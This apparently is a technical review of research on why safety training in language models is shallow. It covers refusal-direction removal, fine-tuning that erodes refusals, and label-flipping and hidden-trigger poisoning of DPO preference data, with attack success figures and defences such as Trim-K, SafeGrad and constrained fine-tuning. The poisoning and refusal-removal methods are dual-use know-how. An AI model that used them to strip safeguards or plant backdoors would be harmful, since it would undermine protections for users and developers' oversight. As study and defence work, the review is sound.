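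Removing the refusal direction from Llama 2 is much less effective when the model's default system prompt is present. Arditi and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests. With the direction removed, attacks on Llama 2 7B succeeded 79.9% of the time without the system prompt and 22.6% with it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen 7B hardly differed, at 74.8% without its prompt and 79.2% with it. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording of the prompts does not explain the gap. Llama 2 seems to respond differently to system-level instructions. Some of its refusals therefore depend on something the single direction does not capture, at least when the system prompt is present.

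Later work found that refusal is more complicated in other models too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind has its own direction, and the directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to the rest. Adding or subtracting any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but removing a direction left other refusal components in place.

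According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of directions can control refusal. The same year, Zhao and colleagues separated the direction for refusing from another that marks a request as harmful. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model's activations still marked the request as harmful. This supports the offset account more directly than the number of directions does, because the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and the attack breaks the link between that distinction and the reply.

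### The pull of the pretraining data

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a reason why the link should be weak from the start. They treat training as data compression. A model that gives a text a high probability can encode it in few bits, $-\log_2 p(\text{text})$, so a model trained on several datasets in effect learns to compress them all with one limited set of parameters. The pretraining data are vastly larger than the safety data, so they have far more influence on how the model uses those parameters.

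What happens when somebody trains the model a little further on something else? In their theory, the quality of compression does not change evenly across the earlier datasets. It changes in inverse proportion to their size:

$$\frac{\text{change on the safety data}}{\text{change on the pretraining data}} \approx \frac{\text{size of the pretraining data}}{\text{size of the safety data}},$$

in absolute terms and up to a constant factor. If the pretraining text were a million times as large as the safety data, a disturbance too small to notice in the model's general knowledge could still wipe out its safety behaviour. They call this elasticity, by analogy with a spring that returns to its resting length, and the resting state is the distribution of the pretraining data.

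In one set of experiments, open models of up to 13 billion parameters were trained towards a behaviour, such as safe answers or a positive tone in film reviews, and then away from it, mainly with supervised fine-tuning. Models that had received more of the first training lost the behaviour faster at the start of the second. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If the trend with size continued, refusals in the largest models would be the easiest to undo, but the models tested were too small to establish that.

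This argument applies to fine-tuning of any kind, and it does not easily explain some facts about attacked chat models. Models that have lost their refusals do not simply revert to their pretrained state. In the experiments of Yi and colleagues, the attacked Llama 2 chat model answered far more harmful requests than the pretrained version, which often failed to follow instructions. The attacked model could still follow instructions, although it had also learned to do so after pretraining, from comparatively little data. Dataset size alone would not explain why it kept this ability but lost its refusals. The attack data contain instructions with answers, so they probably reinforce instruction following while they undo the refusals.

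### Few directions, steep slopes

The arguments so far concern a model's behaviour and activations. Other papers examine the weights, and in particular the gradient.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, asked how many independent patterns a gradient contains. They arranged the gradient for each group of weights as a matrix and computed its singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, which give the strength of each pattern. The share of the gradient that the strongest $k$ patterns account for is

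$$\frac{s_1^2 + \dots + s_k^2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots}.$$

A gradient is low-rank if a small $k$ already gives a share close to 1. The table shows the share for $k = 10$.

| Model | Safety gradient | Maths gradient | Code gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 45% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 48% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 32% | 40% |

In Llama, the gradient from a single safety example captured most of the pattern, overlapping with the gradient from a full batch by more than 0.8 out of 1. That could help explain why attacks need so few examples. If every harmful request paired with a refusal pushes the weights in the same few directions, one example is enough to find most of what an attack has to reverse. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also found that the safety gradient pointed strongly against the gradient from harmful answers, and mostly against those from maths and code.

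But the low rank may come partly from the text, because refusals resemble one another more than maths solutions do. A batch of near-identical apologies would give near-identical gradients even if the model stored refusal in a complicated way. The comparison would be more convincing with a non-safety task whose answers were equally repetitive.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues provide better evidence that the few directions matter. After they trained Llama 3.1 on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate was 95.5%. When they removed the part of each update that conflicted with the safety gradient, the rate was 1.9%.

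If safety depends on so few directions, it is strange that harmless fine-tuning disturbs them. A model with $n$ weights can move in $n$ independent directions, and a random move puts only about $d/n$ of its squared length into any particular $d$ of them. For a model with 8 billion weights and $d = 10$, that is one part in 800 million. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning disturbs the safety directions because they are steep and training curves towards them.

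"Steep" has an exact meaning here. Let $u$ be the average log-probability that the model gives to a reference set of safe answers, and let $\Delta\theta$ be a small change in the weights. If the model starts out optimal on the safe answers, the drop in $u$ is about

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta,$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's predictions react to a change in each direction. Springer and colleagues assume that $F$ is large in a few directions and nearly zero in the rest, so that only movement within those few does damage. They then distinguish two cases.

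If the training gradient points partly into the steep directions from the start, with a component of size $c$, the model has moved about $ct$ in them after training time $t$. Where $\lambda$ is the smallest steepness among those directions, the damage is at least about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda c^2 t^2.$$

If the gradient initially avoids the steep directions, it can still turn towards them, because the gradient changes as the weights change. The movement into the steep directions then starts slowly and grows with $t^2$. If $\gamma$ is the strength of this turning, weighted by steepness, the damage is at least about

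$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{\gamma}{2} t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\gamma^2 t^4.$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage to safety by four if the gradient overlaps with safety-relevant directions from the start, and by sixteen if it has to turn toward them during training. In the second case, the damage is barely visible at first and then looks like a sudden collapse, which is how many experimenters describe the loss of safety under harmless fine-tuning.

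Reversed preference training almost certainly overlaps from the start with the directions on which refusals depend, because part of its first step lowers the log-probability of a refusal. The fourth-power law is therefore more useful for judging the risk from a customer's maths dataset than the risk from reversed pairs. However, neither Springer and colleagues nor Zhang, Ma and colleagues computed the overlap for a reversed pair.

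The theory also goes beyond its evidence. Springer and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They confirmed that a few directions dominate $F$, and built a score for how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights in those directions. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated harmless datasets from harmful and subtly harmful ones, but it did not track harm in the LoRA runs. Neither experiment measured growth over time, and the turning term took too much computation to calculate, so it remains an assumption that real models satisfy that condition.

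Guo, Chen and colleagues dispute part of this account. In their tests, fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety still took one Llama 3.1 model from 0% to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples. Gradient conflict makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it. They found that safety training *flattened* the curvature for refusals by about two orders of magnitude across most of the network. Harmless fine-tuning then raised it again, by a factor of 11.2 in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 for a science quiz. They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a late step that routes a harmful request to a refusal, but leaves most of the model's internal representation of the request intact.

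The rise in curvature may be an effect of losing refusals rather than the cause. The curvature measure is computed from the gradient of the refusal's log-probability, which shrinks when the model is nearly certain to refuse and grows when it isn't. A model that has just lost its refusals would therefore show rising curvature whatever the reason for the loss. The most striking intervention has a similar weakness. Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal at the first token, but those activations feed almost directly into the choice of that token, so nearly any experiment of this kind would produce a high figure.

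The logit lens readings are more informative. In the damaged model, the signal for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. Ten safety examples then brought the attack success rate back to 0%, which would be hard to do if the model had to learn from scratch what to refuse.

The damage may also be less specific to refusal than the paper suggests. Guo, Chen and colleagues call the loss of general ability mild, but after the same 100 examples, their Llama 3.1 model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 69% to 55%, and Qwen2.5's fell from 74% to 70%. These runs retrained every weight. With LoRA, 100 harmless examples left the ordinary Llama 3.1 chat model's attack success rate at 2.4%, compared with 75.4% for full training.

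The table sets out which kind of training each result concerns and which models it comes from.

| Source | Training studied | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, Bai and colleagues | DPO, against toxic text | GPT-2 medium (2019) |
| Qi, Panda and colleagues | Safety training in general | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B |
| Arditi and colleagues | Safety training in general, preference-based and supervised | 13 chat models, 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, 2023–2024 |
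| Ji, Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning in general | Open models up to 13 billion parameters |
| Zhang, Ma and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning of finished chat models | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Springer and colleagues | Fine-tuning in general | Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B |
| Guo, Chen and colleagues | Harmless supervised fine-tuning after extra safety training | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B |

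The evidence about DPO's internal effects comes only from the oldest and smallest model in the table. The results on refusal come from larger and newer models, but none of the models is close to the size of a current frontier model.

### Why did Llama 2 and Gemma 2 hold out?

Llama2-Chat 7B kept its refusals after reversed DPO, and Gemma 2 kept most of its own. If refusal were only a thin offset, reversed DPO should have removed it from these models too.

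Llama 2 is the easier of the two to reconcile with the account, because its refusals were not robust in general. Supervised training on harmful answers removed most of them within six steps. The shift could therefore be cancelled, but DPO did not cancel it, probably because a model can lower the DPO loss by refusing in other words. Springer and colleagues' $u$ has the same limitation, since it falls whenever the reference refusals become less probable, whatever replaces them. Training the model to imitate a harmful answer, by contrast, acts directly on the first few tokens, where the effect of safety training is concentrated.

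Gemma 2 also resisted imitation through LoRA, but ORPO removed most of its refusals with a LoRA correction of the same size. A small change was therefore enough, though ordinary LoRA training didn't find it, so the resistance doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma 2's refusals go deeper. This is perhaps the best argument for the offset account that the resistant models provide. The account must also allow that a given training method may not find a small cancelling change even when one exists.

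A shift in only a few directions can also be large. As in the two-answer example, a model that initially refuses more often can still look safe after the same reversed training, even if its refusals are stored in the same way. This may be part of the explanation for Gemma 2, which gave very few harmful answers at the start, but it can't be all of it. Llama 2 started out about as safe on AdvBench, and imitation training made it unsafe right away.

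The damage that reversed DPO did is harder to explain with this account. Cancelling a small shift should leave the model competent, yet Llama2-Chat 13B could barely hold a conversation afterwards. The reason may be that DPO with unanimous labels has no finite end point, so training can continue past the point of cancellation and damage other abilities. That is consistent with the formula, but no one has checked it by following the 13-billion-parameter model step by step.

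### Explanation or restatement?

The argument that refusal is easy to remove because it is thin would be circular if the only evidence of thinness were that people remove it easily.

Most of the work above avoids this problem because it measures how shallow safety training is without training the refusals away. Lee, Bai and colleagues compared weights; Qi, Panda and colleagues compared predictions token by token; and Arditi and colleagues examined activations. Small weight changes are the weakest evidence, since much successful fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, even when it teaches a model a new ability. The concentration of changes in the opening tokens and the surviving recognition of harm are stronger evidence, because they show what safety training left unchanged.

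If this account is right, safety training that reaches further into the response should also be harder to undo. Qi, Panda and colleagues report some support for this. Extending safety training beyond the first few tokens often made Llama 2 more robust to several kinds of jailbreak, and limiting how much fine-tuning could change the opening tokens reduced the harm from malicious data. Both methods need testing as defences, but the results are also evidence that the depth of safety training has a causal role.

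The account explains differences between models much less well. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 models they examined, including Llama 2, and Llama 2's safety training was shallow by Qi, Panda and colleagues' measure. A property that every model shares cannot explain why reversed DPO broke Baichuan2-Chat but not Llama2-Chat. To explain the difference, someone would have to measure the depth or size of the shift in a range of models before any attack, then check whether the measurements predict how many reversed pairs each model withstands. Springer and colleagues' overlap score is the closest existing measure, but it failed for LoRA, which most of the reversal experiments used.

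## What happens when only some of the pairs are reversed?

Any large preference dataset contains some wrong labels. Annotators misread answers, disagree with each other or click the wrong button, and one of them may reverse labels on purpose. Unlike someone who reverses a whole dataset, these annotators control only part of the data, so the correctly labeled pairs still train the model in the opposite direction. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) treats the most realistic attacker as an annotator who can choose which answer to mark as preferred but cannot change the prompts or answers.

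If a small share of the pairs is reversed by random mistakes, it does little harm. The same number of reversed pairs can do much more harm if somebody chooses them carefully or attaches them to a hidden trigger.

### Random mistakes

Suppose that every honest label prefers the refusal and that a random share $\varepsilon$ of all labels is wrong. The share in favour of refusal is then $1-\varepsilon$, so by the two-answer formula DPO raises the log-odds of refusal by

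$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The table extends the earlier example of a model that complied with a harmful request one time in twelve before its safety training.

| Wrong labels | Shift towards refusal | Odds of refusal multiplied by ($\beta=1$) | Compliance after training ($\beta=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.6/\beta$ | 99 | 0.1% |
| 10% | $2.2/\beta$ | 9 | 1% |
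| 30% | $0.85/\beta$ | 2.3 | 3.7% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 8.3% |

Training shifts the model away from refusal only when more than half of the labels are wrong. At $\beta=0.1$, training on a dataset with 30% wrong labels still multiplies the odds of refusal by about 4,800.

A few wrong labels can even be useful, because without any the DPO loss has no finite optimum. Some developers get the same effect deliberately. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe a "conservative" version of DPO that treats every label as slightly doubtful:

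$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}',$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the DPO loss of a pair as labelled and $\mathcal{L}'$ is its loss with the labels swapped. If the labels are correct, this is exactly the average loss that ordinary DPO would have after a random share $\varepsilon$ of them had gone wrong.

In real data, most prompts appear only once or twice, so there are too few correct labels on the same prompt to outweigh a wrong one. The model has to average over similar prompts, which takes more data. Chowdhury and colleagues proved a bound on the remaining error for a corrected version of DPO. The bound is proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of wrong labels, and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Matching the bound for clean data therefore takes about 1.6 times as many pairs when 10% of labels are wrong, and over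 six times as many when 30% are. The proof assumes that the errors are independent, that the trainer knows their rate, and that the model is log-linear, meaning it scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. In their experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, ordinary DPO still worked with some wrong labels but got much worse at high error rates.

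Their corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L} - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2\varepsilon} \;=\; \mathcal{L} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

The left-hand side subtracts the loss that wrong labels are expected to contribute, so that its average over random errors equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. The right-hand side follows from the identity $\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + m$, where $m$ is the margin of the pair as labelled, so the correction pushes every pair harder in its labelled direction. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this extra push has a constant weight of 0.75, while the ordinary DPO weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks. Wrong labels get the extra push too, and the method relies on correct labels for similar prompts to cancel it.

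### Why chosen reversals can do more damage

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the effect of a single reversal in a log-linear model, where

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta\big)$$

and $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of features with length at most 1. Swapping the labels of a pair adds $m$ to its loss, so it adds the gradient of $m$ to the pair's gradient. In a log-linear model that gradient is

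$$\nabla_\theta m = \beta\,\big[\psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)\big],$$

which doesn't depend on $\theta$. Each reversal therefore shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training, and several reversals shift it by the sum of their vectors.

This explains why the choice of pairs matters. Random reversals add up to a scaled-down version of the honest labels' average effect in the opposite direction, so they weaken that effect without pushing the model in a new direction. Someone who picks the pairs can make the vectors add up in a direction that the honest labels hardly counteract.

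*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, by the same three researchers, compares three ways of choosing which labels to reverse. The researchers trained a log-linear model with 384 features on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit, with 30% of the labels reversed. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting model and one trained on clean labels. The divergence was 0.041 for random reversals, 0.155 for reversals of the pairs with the largest individual effect, and 0.289 for reversals aimed at a particular target model, about seven times the divergence for random reversals. The 30% rate was deliberately severe, and the data did not concern refusals.

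An attacker may also need fewer reversals than known attacks use. When a linear reward model with $n$ features learns from $N$ labels, the labels affect the result only through $n$ weighted totals. Many different sets of labels give the same totals, and some of them differ from the honest labels in far fewer places than others. Kusaka and colleagues derived lower and upper bounds on the smallest number of reversals that leads to a given reward model. They found that existing attacks often used many more than necessary, especially when the pairs far outnumbered the features. A developer who accepts $k$ labels from someone untrusted should therefore allow for a wider range of outcomes than published attacks of that size have produced. The theory assumes fixed features, an attacker who can set the share of annotators preferring each answer to any value, and training that reaches its exact optimum.

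### Hidden triggers

Somebody can add a fixed phrase, called a trigger, to the prompts of the reversed pairs. The model then learns to behave badly when the phrase is present and normally otherwise.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, put such pairs into Anthropic's harmlessness data, then used the data to train 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with DPO. They were therefore poisoning the safety training itself, not attacking a finished chat model. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 of 42,537 pairs, was enough to draw harmful replies when the trigger was present. They cite a minimum of 4% for PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF.

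That comparison involves two differences, the training method and how the pairs were chosen. The 0.5% figure holds only for pairs that the researchers selected for their influence on training, and the PPO figure comes from earlier experiments by Rando and Tramèr. With randomly chosen pairs, DPO also needed 4% to 5%. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's replies from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the average was 3.42 with 0.5% of selected pairs and 3.43 with 4% of random pairs. After only two passes, 0.5% of selected pairs had hardly more effect than random pairs, with averages of 2.09 and 1.99. DPO seems to be more sensitive than PPO to which pairs are poisoned, since the earlier work found no benefit from selecting pairs for PPO by the difference in their rewards. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's separate reward model makes the selection less effective.

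212 pairs can outweigh more than 42,000 because the two-answer formula depends on the majority for each prompt. Among prompts that contain the trigger, every label favours the harmful answer, so the honest pairs provide little opposition there. This explanation also fits the finding that a lower $\beta$, which magnifies the majority's preference, made the models easier to poison.

Without a trigger, the reversed pairs conflict directly with the unaltered ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues then had to reverse 25% of the data, even with selected pairs, to match the effect of reversing a random 50%. They consider 25% impractical in a real setting. Kusaka and colleagues describe an annotator who can change only labels and so could not add a trigger phrase. Checking that nobody has altered the prompts is therefore a useful precaution, even if the labels are hard to check.

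A trigger has a narrower effect than the loss of refusal described in the earlier sections. The triggered behaviour covered many topics, from privacy to violent crime, but appeared only when someone used the phrase. Without the phrase, the model would refuse much as usual, so a low attack success rate on ordinary harmful requests is not evidence that a model has no trigger.

The damage isn't always limited to the exact trigger, though. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) found that paraphrases of a trigger kept part of its effect. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score dropped by 48 points with the original phrase and by 2 to 19 points with paraphrases. In another test, training prompts that gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 were poisoned and those that gave 2022 or 2023 were clean. The damage extended to 2026 and 2027, which had not appeared in training.

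### Does a larger model resist better?

Fu and colleagues tested two attacks, both with a trigger, on 21 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that size did not inherently protect a model. The first attack edited the preferred answers in 3% of the data to mention a particular name, for example that of a company or politician. The second swapped the labels in 5% of the data to damage one quality of the answers, such as helpfulness or truthfulness. The table gives average scores for the smallest and largest model in each series, and higher scores mean a more successful attack.

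| Series | Parameters (billions) | Planted name | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 and 14 | 8 and 78 | 16 and 31 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4 and 14 | 37 and 82 | 24 and 29 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 | 10 and 15 | 13 and 17 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 and 9 | 11 and 9 | 20 and 25 |
| Llama 2 | 7 and 13 | 67 and 12 | 20 and 24 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6 and 9 | 2 and 1 | 24 and 27 |

Fu and colleagues call the pattern mixed, which is true for planted names. But for swapped labels, which are closer to this report's subject, the larger model did worse in all six series. Most of these differences are small. The score measures a drop in quality, so a larger model may do worse because it has more to lose. These swapped labels targeted qualities other than refusal, and even the largest models were small by current standards.

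Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5% in the attack that planted names. The name's frequency rose roughly exponentially with the share. Each extra percentage point multiplied it by about 2.6 in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and by about 4.2 in Llama 3 8B. There was no obvious threshold below which a developer could ignore the poison.

### When can no set of K reversals succeed?

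In a log-linear model, the fixed gradient shifts make it possible to rule out some attacks mathematically. Take the model that an attacker wants the developer to end up with. At that point the honest data still exert a pull towards the ordinary result, and this pull is the gradient $g^\dagger$ of the clean loss. The attack succeeds exactly if the shifts from the reversed pairs cancel it:

$$Vx = -g^\dagger,$$

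where each column of the matrix $V$ is the shift from one pair, and $x$ is a list with a one for every reversed pair and a zero for every other. Finding the solution with the fewest ones is a sparse approximation problem, a kind of problem familiar from signal processing, where engineers try to build a signal from as few components as possible. Deciding whether any solution exists is NP-hard in general, so there is no known fast method for every case. That offers limited comfort, since approximate methods can work well on particular datasets.

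Features have length at most 1, so a single reversal shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$. The attacker therefore needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ reversals. The loss is a sum over pairs, so a dataset ten times as large would make both $g^\dagger$ and this minimum roughly ten times as large. In this theory, the share of reversed pairs therefore matters more than their number.

Yang and colleagues also give stronger conditions. If the attacker can tolerate a leftover gradient of length $r$, no $K$ reversals can succeed when $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$ is larger than $r$ and

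$$\big(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert - r\big)^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big).$$

Here $B$ is the largest shift from any single pair and $\mu$, between 0 and 1, is the greatest similarity in direction between the shifts of any two pairs. Suppose $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert = 10$, $B=1$ and $r=0$. If all the shifts are at right angles to each other, then $\mu=0$, and the condition rules out attacks with up to 99 reversals. With $\mu=0.1$ it rules out attacks with up to 27, and with $\mu=1$ only up to 9. Diverse data are therefore harder to poison, because the attacker can't find many pairs whose shifts point in the same direction.

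A developer would have trouble using this as a guarantee. A large dataset is likely to contain at least two nearly identical pairs, which puts $\mu$ close to 1 and makes the condition weak. The calculation also needs clean labels and a specific target model, and the developer doesn't know the attacker's target. Even if the condition fails, an attack may not exist. Yang and colleagues tested their theory on at most 401 real pairs, with targets they constructed from 7 or 10 known reversals. These tests confirm the algebra but don't show how easily an attacker could reach a target of their own choosing.

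### Finding or containing the bad pairs

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested several methods of finding and deleting poisoned pairs as a defence, and none worked reliably. The methods came from image classification and look for examples with unusual internal representations, gradients or losses. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs that had been deliberately selected, but did poorly against those chosen at random.

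*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes a different approach that needs only an upper limit $K$ on the number of reversed pairs. The developer scores each pair by how far reversing it would shift the gradient. The score is the same for either label, so an attacker can't lower it by reversing the pair. Trim-K deletes the $K$ highest-scoring pairs before training, while a softer version keeps them with reduced weight.

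Trimming causes some error of its own, because it also deletes honest pairs. For $N$ pairs in total, the reversals that survive trimming can shift the average gradient by at most

$$\frac{K}{N-K}\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the highest score among the remaining pairs. If $K$ is 1% of the data, this is about $0.01\,\delta$, and if $K$ is 30%, it is $0.43\,\delta$. Under further assumptions, the bound on the gradient also limits how far the final model can move. The model must be log-linear, training must stay within a bounded region around the reference model, and $K$ must be at least the true number of reversals.

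The next table shows the divergence from the clean model in the 160,000-pair experiment, so lower is better. Two of the rows use a penalty that discourages movement away from the reference model. The researchers set $K$ to zero for the column with clean labels.

| Training method | Clean labels | 30% random | 30% with largest effect | 30% aimed at a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
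| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Reduced weights | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

No method did best in every test. The correction of Chowdhury and colleagues was easily the best against random errors but the worst against targeted ones, where it nearly quadrupled the damage. Its extra push on every label helps only when the errors are spread evenly enough to cancel, and targeted errors are not.

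Trim-K's best result, 0.018, comes from a test that favored it, because the attacker reversed exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data. Against the targeted attack, Trim-K deleted only 42% of the reversed pairs and did slightly worse than plain DPO. Trim-K with the penalty did much better, but most of the gain came from the penalty, since DPO with the penalty alone reached 0.130.

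These defences can also make results worse when few labels are reversed. In further tests with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, the penalised methods beat plain DPO when 20% or 30% of the labels were reversed. At 5% they did worse on all three, because the penalty moved the model further from the clean result than the attack did. A developer who expects a few hostile annotators among many honest ones may be better off with plain DPO.

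The developer also has to guess $K$. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, trimming wastes honest data. In one test, the researchers chose $K$ by comparing trained models with a clean reference, which a developer under attack would not have. Even with that reference, their choice reached the true 20% in only 15 of 36 cases.

In a neural network, the shift caused by a reversed pair changes as the weights change, so the guarantee doesn't carry over. Trim-K with the penalty still did best in a preliminary test on a very small network, with a divergence of 0.115, against 0.213 for plain DPO and 0.141 for DPO with the penalty. PoisonBench provides a partial test of other objectives on an actual language model. Fu and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B with swapped labels and a trigger, targeting helpfulness and harmlessness. The attack's average score was 30.0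 under DPO and only slightly lower, 28.6, with the correction for random errors. IPO, the squared-error alternative, did best at 22.7, though the poisoned IPO model also differed more from its clean counterpart when the trigger was absent.

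## Can a model be trained to resist reversal, and how would one know?

Some defences against reversal work well in tests, but most of those require the defender to run the fine-tuning. A company that hosts fine-tuning can change the loss function it applies to a customer's data. A developer who releases the weights can only prepare the model in advance, and when researchers re-tested two well-known methods for this, both failed. Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data may last longer, but it covers only certain subjects and does not preserve refusals.

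### Who controls the loss function

*Defending against Reverse Preference Attacks is Difficult* (Rosati et al., 2024) extended the problem from fixed preference pairs to reinforcement learning. The attacker reverses the reward so that harmful answers score well, and the model finds such answers by trial and error. Safety-trained models learned harmful behaviour easily this way. Rosati and colleagues then adapted several existing defences to reinforcement learning and grouped them by who controls the loss function.

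In an "online" defence, the defender controls the training loss. The attacker's reward still drives the training, but the defender adds a term that keeps refusals probable, and this protected the models effectively. In an "offline" defence, the developer changes the weights beforehand and cannot control the loss that the attacker later uses. Offline defences were less effective. A developer who hosts fine-tuning can use an online defence, but one who releases the weights can use only an offline defence.

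The earlier model with two possible answers shows how much the added term can do. Suppose the model complies 1% of the time, and a customer submits DPO pairs that all prefer compliance. Unanimous labels have no finite end point, so compliance rises towards 100%. Now let the provider add $-\rho \log \pi_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x)$ to the loss. If $q$ is the probability of complying, the two terms balance where

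$$\rho\, q = \beta\,\sigma(-m).$$

With $\beta = 1$, compliance settles at about 9% when $\rho = 1$ and about 3% when $\rho = 10$. Anyone with the weights can set $\rho$ to zero. A real provider also has refusals for only a sample of harmful prompts and depends on the protection spreading to the rest.

### Constraints during hosted fine-tuning

The simplest online defence mixes refusals into the customer's data. It works when little of that data is harmful, but fails as the harmful share grows. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) traced the failure to a conflict between the gradients from the customer's data and those from the provider's safety examples. On harmless data the two were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.02. The similarity fell to −0.05 when 25% of the data was harmful and to −0.16 when all of it was, so the customer's updates increasingly worked against the safety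 examples.

SafeGrad removes the conflicting part. Whenever the customer's gradient $g_{\text{user}}$ points against the safety gradient $g_{\text{align}}$, the provider replaces it with

$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{align}}}{\lVert g_{\text{align}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{align}},$$

which is at right angles to the safety gradient. The provider then adds the safety gradient itself. Its safety loss measures how far the model's predictions on 100 trusted prompts have drifted from those of the original model, which gives more information than a few target refusals would.

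The table shows results for Gemma 3 4B, trained on 1,000 examples of a sentiment-classification task with some harmful examples mixed in. A judge model assessed replies to 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Method | Unsafe replies, 5% harmful data | 10% harmful | 25% harmful | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Refusals mixed into the data | 3.1% | 16.7% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
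| Alternating between customer and safety data | 13.1% | 26.8% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

SafeGrad lowered accuracy by about half a point on an easy task. A cosine similarity of −0.16 means that the correction removes a component only 16% as long as the gradient, leaving nearly 99% of the gradient's length. Such a small correction fits Zhang, Ma and colleagues' evidence that safety depends on a few directions, and would be surprising if refusal were spread widely through the network.

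A different constraint targets the opening words of the reply, where safety training has most of its effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that compares each token's probability with its probability under the original model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right).$$

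Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the loss limits change at that position. Training starts the same as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. As a token becomes more probable than it was in the original model, its weight in the gradient shrinks. If the probability grows tenfold, a token with $\beta_t = 2$ keeps 2% of its weight, and one with $\beta_t = 0.1$ keeps 89%. Qi, Panda and colleagues used large values for the first five tokens and a small one for the rest, so the model could learn the customer's task but had difficulty changing how its responses begin.

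| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B Chat, ordinary | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma 7B, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient persona | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
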